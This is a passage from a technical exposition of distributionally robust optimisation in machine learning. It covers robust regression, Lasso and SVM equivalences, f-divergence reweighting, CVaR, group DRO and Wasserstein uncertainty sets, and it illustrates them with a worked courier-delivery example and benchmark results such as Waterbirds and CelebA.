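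The changes $\Delta X$ and $\Delta y$ add $\Delta X\,\theta - \Delta y$ to the residual. The length of this vector is at most $\rho\sqrt{\|\theta\|^2+1}$, and the adversary can reach that length and point the vector in the direction of the existing residual. Therefore

$$\max_{\Delta X,\,\Delta y} \|(X+\Delta X)\theta - (y+\Delta y)\| \;=\; \|X\theta-y\| + \rho\sqrt{\|\theta\|^2+1}.$$

The right-hand side is ordinary regression plus a penalty on large weights, with no adversary left in it. This is very close to the Tikhonov (or ridge) regularisation that statisticians already used to prevent overfitting. According to El Ghaoui and Lebret, the robust version adds an exact bound on the damage and a principled way to set the penalty, since $\rho$ is the size of the measurement error. Solving the robust problem takes about as much computation as a singular value decomposition, a routine matrix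 calculation.

Suppose two columns of $X$ are identical, as when two instruments measure the same distance. Weights of $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ fit the data equally well, but errors can add up to $\sqrt5\,\rho \approx 2.24\rho$ to the residual with the first and only $\sqrt3\,\rho \approx 1.73\rho$ with the second. Because the penalty is smaller when the weight is shared, the robust solution uses both instruments.

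The adversary in this problem can coordinate errors across the whole table, but errors from real instruments are rarely coordinated in this way. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) criticises methods that guard against such an adversary because their average results are usually unsatisfactory. One remedy is to rule out impossible errors. In signal processing, for instance, the same measurement often appears in several rows of $X$, so an error in it must appear in all of them. El Ghaoui and Lebret show how to include such structure and still solve the problem in polynomial time.

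### Penalties that were already robust

Changing the shape of the adversary's budget changes the penalty. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor gave each feature its own budget, so that the adversary can change column $j$ of $X$ by a vector of length at most $c_j$. The worst residual norm is then

$$\|X\theta - y\| + \sum_j c_j|\theta_j|.$$

With equal budgets, this is the Lasso, a method that sets many weights exactly to zero. Splitting the weight between the two identical instruments no longer helps, because weights of $(2,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both add $2c$.

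Robustness also explains why the Lasso sets some weights to zero. A feature helps reduce the error only if its column has a component along the residual that the other features leave. If that component has length at most $c_j$, the adversary can remove it, so a robust learner gives the feature no weight. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) uses this result to give the Lasso penalty a physical meaning, resilience to noise in the features.

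In a paper published in 2009, the same three researchers found a similar equivalence for support vector machines. These classifiers use labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1 - y(\theta\cdot x + \beta))$, where $\beta$ is a constant offset. The loss is zero only for examples on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. Let the adversary move the training inputs by a total distance of at most $c$, divided among them as he likes. Moving one input by a distance $r$ raises its loss by at most $r\|\theta\|$, so the total loss rises by at most $c\|\theta\|$. If no linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, at least one example is always on the wrong side, and the adversary can reach this maximum by spending the whole budget on it. The robust problem is then

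$$\min_{\theta,\beta}\; \sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\,1-y_i(\theta\cdot x_i+\beta)\big) + c\|\theta\|,$$

which is a support vector machine with its usual kind of penalty on the weights. A budget for movement shared among the examples reappears in later methods based on the Wasserstein distance.

*Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* reports that Xu and colleagues used the equivalence to prove consistency, meaning that the classifier's accuracy approaches the best achievable as data accumulate. Earlier proofs had relied on measures of the classifier's capacity or stability.

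These equivalences justify methods that already worked, but they do not make those methods more robust, because ridge regression and the Lasso produce the same model whether or not the user knows about the adversary. Users commonly set the penalty by cross-validation on data from a single source, so the budget may not match any shift that will occur. The budgets also suit small errors spread over many entries. If a clerk types 3,000 minutes instead of 30, the error far exceeds a budget meant for imprecise stopwatches, and the guarantee no longer holds.

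### Deleted features

Some disturbances are large but affect only a few features, as when spammers stop using a word that used to give them away or pixels in a camera fail. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, modelled such changes by letting an adversary set at most $K$ features of each example to zero after training.

To do the most damage, the adversary deletes the features that contribute most to the correct answer. For an example with label $y$, feature $j$ contributes $y\theta_j x_j$ to the margin, so the worst hinge loss is

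$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,\theta\cdot x + s\big),$$

where $s$ is the sum of the $K$ largest contributions. Suppose an example with label $+1$ has three features, all equal to 1. Weights of $(3,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$ both give it a score of 3 and no loss. After one deletion, the scores fall to 0 and 2, with losses of 1 and 0. The robust classifier therefore avoids relying on any single feature.

Finding $s$ is still a maximisation, but linear programming duality turns it into an equivalent minimisation, which can be merged with the search for the weights:

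$$s = \min_{z,\,v}\; Kz + \sum_j v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad z + v_j \ge y\theta_j x_j,\;\; v_j \ge 0.$$

The result is a single quadratic program with roughly one variable for every entry in the data table. A thousand examples with a thousand features need about a million variables, compared with about two thousand for a support vector machine.

Globerson and Roweis tested the method on artificial data with 20 features, one of them far more informative than the others. They trained on complete data and then deleted the informative feature from test examples with increasing probability. The error of a support vector machine rose steadily, while the error of the robust classifier, trained with $K=1$, stayed roughly constant. The method was built for this kind of deletion, so the result confirms the mathematics more than it shows that real shifts look like this. On handwritten digits, deleting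 the 50 pixels the adversary chose made an 8 look like a 5 and a 9 look like a 7.

The adversary can do more damage than a broken camera, because it knows the correct label and can delete different pixels from every image. In a milder version, it must delete the same features from all examples. That problem is also convex, but Globerson and Roweis found no efficient alternative to trying every combination of deleted features, and deleting just two pixels from a 784-pixel image already allows 306,936 combinations. *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* later used a linear programming approximation for a similar problem and proved bounds on the resulting risk.

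### Matching feature averages under covariate shift

Sometimes the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test distribution, which show how the inputs have shifted but not which labels go with them. Importance weighting suits this case, but according to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017), a few examples, or even one, can get enormous weights and dominate the model.

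Their alternative, which they introduced in 2014, lets an adversary choose the labelling rule $Q(y\mid x)$. He must reproduce certain averages from the training data, such as the share of late parcels and the average distance that late parcels travelled. The learner chooses predicted probabilities $\hat P(y\mid x)$ to solve

$$\min_{\hat P}\; \max_{Q}\; \mathbb E_{x\sim \tilde P,\; y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[-\log \hat P(y\mid x)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{x\sim \bar P,\; y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}[\phi(x,y)] = \hat\phi.$$

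Here $\phi$ lists the quantities to match, and $\hat\phi$ gives their averages in the training data. The loss applies to test inputs and the constraint to training inputs. The learner does not know the true labelling rule, so the adversary can choose any rule that matches these averages.

The solution has the form

$$\hat P(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(\frac{\bar p(x)}{\tilde p(x)}\;\lambda\cdot\phi(x,y)\right),$$

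where $\lambda$ is a vector of fitted weights. The density ratio is the inverse of the one in importance weighting, and it controls how confident the prediction is. Suppose there are two labels, and $\lambda\cdot\phi$ is higher by 2 for the first. If the input is equally common in the training and test distributions, the model gives the first label a probability of 88%. If the input is ten times as common in the test distribution, the probability falls to 55%. For an input that never occurs in training, the model gives both labels 50%.

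This caution becomes a problem when there are many features, because most test inputs then lie far from the training data and the predictions are close to uniform. Liu and Ziebart's 2017 version assumes that the averages also hold for a wider distribution of inputs, which the modeller chooses. Choosing the training distribution gives the 2014 method, and choosing the test distribution gives importance weighting. In an example with 100 points, two features and 5% label noise, test loss fell as the chosen distribution widened from the training distribution towards the test distribution, but rose again when it reached the test distribution. Choosing the intermediate distribution requires knowledge of the task, such as which features mean the same thing in both settings.

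### Delage and Ye's general problem

By 2010, researchers had a collection of separate results, each with its own derivation. In that year Delage and Ye stated one uncertainty set for a broad class of decisions. Let $\xi$ be the vector of uncertain quantities, with estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. As Kuhn and colleagues set it out, the set contains every distribution $Q$ on a given range of values that satisfies

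$$(\mathbb E_Q[\xi]-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb E_Q[\xi]-\hat\mu) \le \gamma_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E_Q\big[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^\top\big] \preceq \gamma_2\hat\Sigma.$$

The first condition keeps the true mean within $\sqrt{\gamma_1}$ standard deviations of its estimate. The second limits the average squared distance from $\hat\mu$, in every direction, to $\gamma_2$ times the estimated variance. Delage and Ye showed how to choose $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ from the sample size so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. Blanchet and colleagues note that the robust problem often becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that standard software can solve. The same method could then be used for many decisions without deriving a closed-form solution for each.

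These conditions use the variance of the uncertain quantities. Some later methods penalise the variance of the loss, which also depends on the decision. If the courier firm quotes 20 minutes, every delivery in its original records has a loss of 100, so the variance of the loss is zero, although the delivery times have a variance of 64.

Suppose the firm wants this set to cover the year in which half its parcels go to the remote district. The mean delivery time would then be 20 minutes, 6 above the estimate of 14, and the average squared distance from 14 would be 136. The smallest values that admit this year are $\gamma_1 = (6/8)^2 \approx 0.56$ and $\gamma_2 = 136/64 \approx 2.1$. If the only other restriction is that delivery times cannot be negative, the worst expected squared loss for a quote $\theta$ is

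$$136 + 12\,|\theta-14| + (\theta-14)^2.$$

The best quote is 14, the same as for ERM, with a guaranteed loss of 136. The set covers the growth of the remote district, but it also contains distributions with a mean of 8 minutes. A higher quote suits the growth, while a lower one suits those distributions. If the firm adds that every delivery takes between 10 and 30 minutes, the set no longer includes the low means, so the best quote rises to 20 and the guaranteed loss falls to 100.

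### Why more data do not shrink a moment set to the truth

As the sample grows, the firm can let $\gamma_1$ shrink towards 0 and $\gamma_2$ towards 1, because its estimates of the mean and variance approach the true values. In the limit, the set contains every distribution on the permitted range with a mean of 14 and a variance of 64. If delivery times have no upper limit, this includes a distribution in which one parcel in fifty takes 70 minutes and the others take just under 13. That distribution would remain in the set even if the firm had a million records showing only deliveries of 10 or 30 minutes.

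This does no harm to a quote under squared loss, but it can matter for other decisions. Suppose the firm considers refunding customers whose parcels take 70 minutes or longer. Its records suggest that it would never pay a refund, but under the moment set it must budget for refunds on one delivery in fifty. Blanchet and colleagues criticise Delage and Ye's set for this reason, but exempt decisions that, like the quote, depend only on means and variances. The semiconductor seller was in a similar position, because the record of past demand supported a small order but the mean and variance of that demand did not.

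According to Kuhn and colleagues, this weakness led researchers to turn, from about 2013, to sets of distributions within a chosen distance, or radius, of the empirical distribution. When the radius is zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution. If the radius shrinks at a suitable rate as data accumulate, the robust problem approaches ordinary expected-loss minimisation under the true distribution.

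## General methods that reweight the training data

One way to build a set of distributions around the training data is to keep the examples fixed and vary only their weights. An adversary can then choose the weights from the losses alone, without knowing the inputs, the labels or the form of the model, so the same method works for any learner that has a loss function.

*Robust Supervised Learning* (Bagnell, 2005) presents an algorithm that wraps a broad class of existing learners and protects them against a bounded change in the distribution of inputs. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) develops the optimisation theory for a family of sets of allowed reweightings. Duchi and Namkoong studied what such sets achieve when the learner has only a sample.

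### A budget for changing the weights

ERM gives each of $n$ examples a weight of $1/n$. Let the adversary multiply the weight of example $i$ by a factor $t_i \ge 0$, where the factors average 1 so that the weights still sum to one. An f-divergence charges him $f(t_i)$ for each factor. The function $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$, so leaving a weight alone costs nothing. The average charge is the divergence between the new distribution and the old one. For distributions in general, the definition is

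$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb E_P\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)\right],$$

where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ multiplies the probability that $P$ gives to an outcome. The uncertainty set of radius $r$ contains every $Q$ whose divergence from the sample is at most $r$.

Two common choices are the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$, and the chi-square divergence, with $f(t) = \tfrac12(t-1)^2$. Some authors omit the $\tfrac12$, which makes the set smaller for the same radius.

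The adversary can't invent examples. If the courier firm has no records from a new city, no reweighting will produce one.

### Finding the worst weights

For a model with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the adversary maximises $\frac1n\sum_i t_i\ell_i$ subject to two conditions: the factors must average 1, and the average charge must not exceed $r$. Giving the first condition a multiplier $\eta$ and the second a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ turns his problem into the maximisation of

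$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[t_i(\ell_i-\eta) - \lambda f(t_i)\big] + \lambda r + \eta.$$

Each factor now appears in a term of its own, so he can choose it without regard to the others. The largest value of $ts - f(t)$ over $t \ge 0$ is known as the convex conjugate $f^*(s)$. The worst-case loss is therefore

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\;\left\{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right) + \lambda r + \eta\right\}.$$

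This is the dual form. The two sides are equal because equal weights use none of the divergence budget, which is enough for strong duality to hold. The learner can therefore replace the search for a worst case with an ordinary minimisation over the model, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ together, which is convex whenever the loss is convex. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that robust linear problems remain solvable in polynomial time with almost all the usual divergences.

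The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as the price of the budget and determines how sharply the weights respond to the losses. With the chi-square divergence, the worst factors are

$$t_i = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 + \frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right),$$

so they rise in a straight line with the loss, and examples below a cutoff get no weight at all. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence they are proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\lambda}$. These are the weights of the tilted loss with tilt $1/\lambda$. Tilting fixes the price and lets the adversary spend what he likes, whereas a radius fixes the budget and leaves the price to adjust.

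A learner that trains by gradients can also use the weights directly. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the average of the examples' gradients under the adversary's weights, so each step computes the losses, finds the weights and updates the model. Computing every loss at every step is slow on a large dataset. A small random batch is faster, but it contains fewer hard examples for the adversary to choose from, which biases the estimate of the worst-case loss downwards. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) bounded this bias in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They proved that, for convex losses, the number of gradient evaluations need not grow with the size of the training set or the number of model parameters. In experiments on the image datasets MNIST and ImageNet, their algorithms were 9 to 36 times more efficient than methods that used all the data at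 every step.

### The worst case as mean plus spread

For the chi-square divergence, the worst-case loss has a simple formula, which Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive as follows. Write $t_i = 1 + u_i$. The changes $u_i$ average zero, and the budget requires $\frac1n\sum_i u_i^2 \le 2r$. With $\bar\ell$ for the mean loss,

$$\frac1n\sum_i (1+u_i)\,\ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell + \frac1n\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell) \;\le\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

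The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz. The two sides are equal when each change is proportional to the example's distance from the mean loss:

$$u_i = \sqrt{2r}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}}.$$

At the courier firm's ERM quote of 14 minutes, eight deliveries have a loss of 16 and two have a loss of 256. The mean is 64 and the standard deviation is 96. With a radius of 0.02, $\sqrt{2r}$ is 0.2, so the worst-case loss is $64 + 0.2\times96 = 83.2$. The adversary multiplies the weight of each short delivery by 0.9 and of each long one by 1.4, which raises the long deliveries' share of the total weight from 20% to 28%. These factors reach the radius exactly, since $0.8\times\tfrac12(0.1)^2 + 0.2\times\tfrac12(0.4)^2 = 0.02$.

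The firm can do better than 83.2 by changing its quote. The best reply to a share of 28% is 15.6 minutes, which has a worst-case loss of 80.64.

The factor 2 under the root comes from the $\tfrac12$ in $f$. For other smooth divergences, the formula holds approximately at small radii, with $2r/f''(1)$ in place of $2r$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also has $f''(1)=1$, and its worst-case loss at 14 minutes is 84.1, close to the chi-square value. Gotoh and Kim find the same factor when the learner starts from an average over the worst cases instead of the ordinary mean.

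The formula is exact only if none of the adversary's factors would have to be negative. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 100 and one has a loss of 0. The mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 30, so with a radius of 0.1 the formula gives 103.4, although no reweighting can push the average above 100. Minimising the formula can also favour worse predictions. Raising the loss of 0 to 100 would lower the formula's value from 103.4 to 100, while the true worst-case loss would stay at 100.

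A direct penalty on variance also has a practical drawback, because it is usually non-convex even when the loss is convex. Duchi and Namkoong give a simple absolute-error problem in which the standard deviation of the loss has several local minima. The robust objective stays convex, and when the radius is small it closely approximates the variance penalty.

### A radius against overfitting and a radius against shift

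How large should the radius be? If the only danger is sampling error, statistics supplies an answer. Ben-Tal and colleagues choose the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with a stated probability. For data that fall into $m$ categories, the radius is

$$r = \frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where the last factor is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of a chi-square distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The rule is an approximation for large samples. The courier firm has two categories, 10 and 30 minutes, so for 95% confidence the radius is about $1.92/n$.

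A radius meant for distribution shift, by contrast, has to stay fixed. The table compares the two policies for samples in which a fifth of deliveries take 30 minutes:

| Records | Radius for 95% confidence | Quote at that radius | Quote at a fixed radius of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0192 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.000192 | 14.2 | 15.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000192 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

The two quotes happen to agree with a hundred records. With a million, the confidence set is so small that using it is almost the same as ERM, and a firm that relied on it would have no protection if the remote district's share rose to 28%.

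A shrinking radius is still useful because, of two models with similar average losses, the robust objective is lower for the one whose losses vary less, and that model's average loss is a more reliable guide to its true risk. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, in one constructed problem, the robust method's excess risk falls at a rate of $\log n/n$, compared with $1/\sqrt n$ for ERM. In their classification experiments, the method improved accuracy on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones. When the model's assumptions are correct, however, ERM is already efficient and the robust method adds a bias of order $1/\sqrt n$.

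The choice of $f$ determines how much a fixed radius slows learning. Duchi and Namkoong consider functions that grow like $t^k$ for large $t$. A smaller $k$ penalises large factors less, which widens the set and makes its worst case depend more on rare, high losses. The chi-square divergence has $k=2$ and keeps the ordinary rate of $1/\sqrt n$ up to a logarithmic factor. The slower rate of $1/n^{1/4}$ mentioned earlier corresponds to $k=4/3$.

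They also simulated a shift by training linear classifiers on 100 examples and then gradually rotating the true boundary until it was reversed. ERM had the lowest average loss with no rotation, and the most cautious robust model, with $k = 1.5$, had the lowest under large rotations. Confident predictions have high loss when the boundary is reversed, so the robust model may have done well by being less confident rather than by finding a rule that still works after the shift.

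### The worst fraction of cases

A radius of 0.02 is hard to interpret. The conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, replaces it with that fraction. Its uncertainty set is the one with capped weights described earlier, where no weight may exceed $1/\alpha$ times its original value. The dual form becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_\eta\;\left\{\eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,\ell-\eta)\big]\right\},$$

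where the best $\eta$ is the loss that separates the worst fraction from the rest.

For the courier firm, the worst 20% means the two records with the highest loss. Below a quote of 20 minutes these are the two 30s, with a loss of $(30-\theta)^2$ each, and above 20 they are two of the 10s, with a loss of $(\theta-10)^2$ each. The average is smallest at 20, where it is 100. This is the quote that protected both districts when the firm knew which parcel went where, and CVaR finds it from the ten delivery times alone. Larger fractions give less cautious answers:

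| Worst fraction that counts | Highest remote share allowed | Quote (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ERM) | 20% | 14 |
| 80% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 40% | 18 |
| 20% | 100% | 20 |

CVaR also bounds the average loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, whether or not anyone has named it. The proof takes one line. Let a group with distribution $P_k$ have a share $\alpha_k \ge \alpha$ of the population $P$. For any threshold $\eta$,

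$$\mathbb E_{P_k}[\ell] \;\le\; \eta + \mathbb E_{P_k}\big[\max(0,\ell-\eta)\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\mathbb E_{P}\big[\max(0,\ell-\eta)\big] \;\le\; \eta + \frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E_P\big[\max(0,\ell-\eta)\big].$$

The middle step holds because the group's average has weight $\alpha_k$ in the population average and no one else's contribution is negative. Minimising the right-hand side over $\eta$ gives $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$.

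A bound on every group's loss does not guarantee the best result for the worst group. In the example where remote deliveries take 20 or 40 minutes, with one of each in the records, the robust quote for known districts is 22.5. The worst 20% of records now includes the 40-minute delivery and one of the 10-minute ones, so it mixes the districts, and CVaR leads to a quote of 25. The average loss in the nearby district is then 225, compared with 156.25 under the robust quote. CVaR gave the right answer earlier because deliveries within each district were identical.

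Groups that make up less than a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data get no guarantee. To cover the smallest group in Waterbirds, which has 56 photographs, $\alpha$ would have to be about 1.2%. The whole model would then depend on the 56 worst-fitting training images, which may include mislabelled ones.

### When badly served users leave

A model can also cause the shift itself. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied services that retrain on data from their own users. People for whom the service works badly tend to leave, so the next model has less data from people like them and works even worse for them. The operator often does not know which groups exist.

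In their model, new users arrive at a constant rate, and the fraction of each group that stays after a round falls as the group's average loss $R$ rises. Suppose this fraction is $e^{-R}$, and two groups of equal size have right answers of −1 and 1. With squared loss, ERM predicts 0, and everyone has a loss of 1. If chance makes the second group 1% larger and the first 1% smaller, the prediction moves to 0.01. The larger group's loss falls to about 0.98, and the smaller group's rises to about 1.02. After departures and arrivals, the deviation has grown from 1% to about 1.1%. It keeps growing in later rounds, so a service that started out fair becomes unfair without any change in its method.

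Hashimoto and colleagues replace ERM with DRO over a chi-square set, defining the divergence without the factor of $\tfrac12$. If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the users, a radius of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$ puts each group's distribution inside the set, so the worst-case loss is an upper bound on every group's loss, as CVaR is. This radius is larger than necessary. For $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 16, but a radius of $1/\alpha - 1 = 4$ is enough to contain any such group. If the worst-case loss is low enough in each round, no group's share falls below $\alpha$, so the bound still holds in the next round. How low the loss must be depends on how readily users leave, which an operator may not know.

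They first tested the idea in a simulation with two groups that a single classifier could serve well. Under ERM, accuracy on one group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds in most runs. Under DRO, it stayed at about 80%.

The second test used an autocomplete system for typing tweets. The researchers trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in different mixes of African-American English and standard American English. They then asked 1,000 online workers to use the system to copy out tweets in one of the two dialects, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and say whether they would keep using it. They used the answers to simulate how the user population would change over time. DRO raised median satisfaction among the minority from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with slight decreases for the majority. The workers gave real opinions, but no users actually left,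 and the workers copied an assigned dialect that may not have been their own. Satisfaction also did not closely track the training loss. The minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, apparently because people valued help with slang more than help with common words.

Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the hard cases it protects may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

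### Training on the worst named group

If each training example carries a group label, the adversary can reweight whole groups instead of single examples. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest loss. The uncertainty set can include very large shifts in the mix of groups without including every reweighting of individual examples. The labels are needed only during training, and the trained model can make predictions without them.

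The algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group and updates the weights and the model together:

1. Start with an initial model and, for example, equal group weights.
2. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for each, and draw a training example from it.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the model's loss on the example and $\eta_q$ a small step size. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
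4. Move the model's settings a step of size $\eta_\theta q_g$ in the direction that lowers the loss on the example.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the courier firm starts at 14 minutes with equal weights, $\eta_q = 0.001$ and $\eta_\theta = 0.01$. If the algorithm draws a remote delivery, the loss of 256 raises that district's weight from 50% to 56%, and the quote rises to 14.18. If it draws a nearby delivery, that district's weight rises only to 50.4%, and the quote falls to 13.96. The quote therefore tends to rise until it reaches 20, where the losses are equal and the two districts push the quote equally in opposite directions.

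An earlier version picked only the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. With gradual updates and a convex loss, the expected error falls as one over the square root of the number of steps. Training takes less than 5% longer than ERM.

### Why large networks need regularisation

Reweighting can change a model only where a lower loss on some examples means a higher loss on others. Duchi and Namkoong give a case without this conflict. If a linear model is correct and its errors are symmetric with a single peak, the true coefficients are best under every f-divergence set, so the robust solution is the same as the ordinary one. Large neural networks also avoid the conflict, because they can fit every training example almost perfectly. No group then has a high training loss for the adversary to upweight, and the model's failures appear only on new data.

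Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 on three datasets. They had made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to tell blond from dark hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images showed blond men. In MultiNLI, contradictory sentences often contained words such as "never", so a model could use these words as a shortcut. The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst group, in per cent:

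| Training | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on settings | ERM | 21.3 | 37.8 | – |
| Strong penalty on settings | Group DRO | 84.6 | 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | ERM | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. Early stopping meant a single pass through the images instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. Both prevent the network from fitting every training example, so it fits some better than others. ERM then fits the rare group poorly, so regularisation alone lowered its worst-group accuracy on the image datasets. Group DRO keeps the network fitting the rare group well, and because regularisation also narrows the gap between training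 and test accuracy, this benefit carries over to new images. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did.

Small groups are still more prone to overfitting than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

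On images, sampling every group equally often achieved much of the benefit of group DRO without an adversary. After tuning, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, while equal sampling reached 88.0% and 83.3%. On MultiNLI, as described earlier, equal sampling failed. The Waterbirds results also benefited from a validation set with balanced backgrounds, which made tuning easier than a random sample of the training data would have.

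The group labels did not have to be exact. On CelebA, replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%.

### Worst-group training in 2025 and 2026

Group DRO is now a standard baseline, and newer methods match or beat it on the datasets that it is best known for. *SAGE* (2026) reports that its worst-group accuracy is 89.9% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting, which trains a network by ERM and then refits its last layer on data balanced by group, reaches 92.9% and 88.3%. The difference on CelebA is smaller than the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, refitting only the last layer is enough, which suggests that the ERM network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

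Much current work tries to do without group labels, which are costly to collect. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) looks for the groups in the data and compares its results with those of group DRO, which uses the labels. Some methods that appear to need no group labels still depend on them for tuning. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to the examples that a first model got wrong. In the *SAGE* comparison, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when the validation data have group labels. Without them it falls to 40.6%, about the same as unregularised ERM in 2019. But DISC reaches 88.7% on Waterbirds with no group labels at all.

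Regularisation is also still needed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) repeats the warning that a low training loss on a minority group does not guarantee accuracy on new cases from that group.

Other researchers are changing the problem that group DRO solves. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) treats both the mix of groups and the distribution within each group as uncertain. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts worst-group training to settings where the training data must be kept private. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies worst-group training to patients grouped by the combination of medical tests they have had. Each group's share of the data depends on which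 tests doctors ordered when the data were collected, so a change in clinical practice would shift the mix.

Researchers now also use worst-group accuracy to evaluate models that were not trained with group DRO. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) applies it to models that classify images without training on the specific task. In one of its tests, UrbanCars, the model must classify a car as urban or country despite two misleading clues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. As the title indicates, making such models larger does not by itself mitigate bias.

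## General methods that move the training data

Reweighting can make the courier firm's 30-minute deliveries more or less common, but it can't turn one into a 31-minute delivery. Suppose roadworks add a minute to every trip to the remote district next year. No recorded delivery took 31 minutes, so the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences of the new distribution from the records are both infinite, however small the delay. A set built from either divergence therefore excludes the new distribution at any radius.

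Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, recommend the Wasserstein distance because a set of distributions built from it can include values that never occurred in training.

### The cost of moving a distribution

Think of a distribution $P$ as a pile of sand and of $Q$ as the shape it has to take. Moving one unit of sand from $z'$ to $z$ costs $c(z,z')$. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and the optimal transport cost is the total under the cheapest plan:

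$$W_c(Q,P) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,[c(z,z')],$$

where $\pi$ must start from $P$ and end at $Q$. If $c$ is the distance between the two places, this cost is the Wasserstein distance.

The roadworks move a fifth of the probability by 1 minute, so the distance is 0.2 minutes. If half of next year's parcels go to the remote district, 30% of the probability moves from 10 minutes to 30, and the distance is $0.3\times20 = 6$ minutes. A set with a radius of 6 minutes contains both distributions.

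The $p$-Wasserstein distance averages the $p$-th power of the distance each point moves, then takes the $p$-th root. For $p=2$, the two figures become 0.45 and 10.95. Long moves count for more as $p$ grows, and in the limit only the longest move matters, which gives 1 and 20. Kuhn and colleagues show that counting every move as 1, however short, gives the total-variation distance. Under this distance, replacing the 30s with 31s is as large a change as replacing them with 3,000s.

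The modeller can also rule out some moves by giving them an infinite cost. Sinha and colleagues do this for label changes, so that only the inputs move, and suggest doing the same for changes outside a chosen region of an image.

### A price on movement

To find the worst distribution in the set, suppose first that the adversary has no budget and instead pays a price $\gamma$ for each unit of transport cost. No shared limit then connects the examples, so he moves each one to the place where the loss minus the payment is highest:

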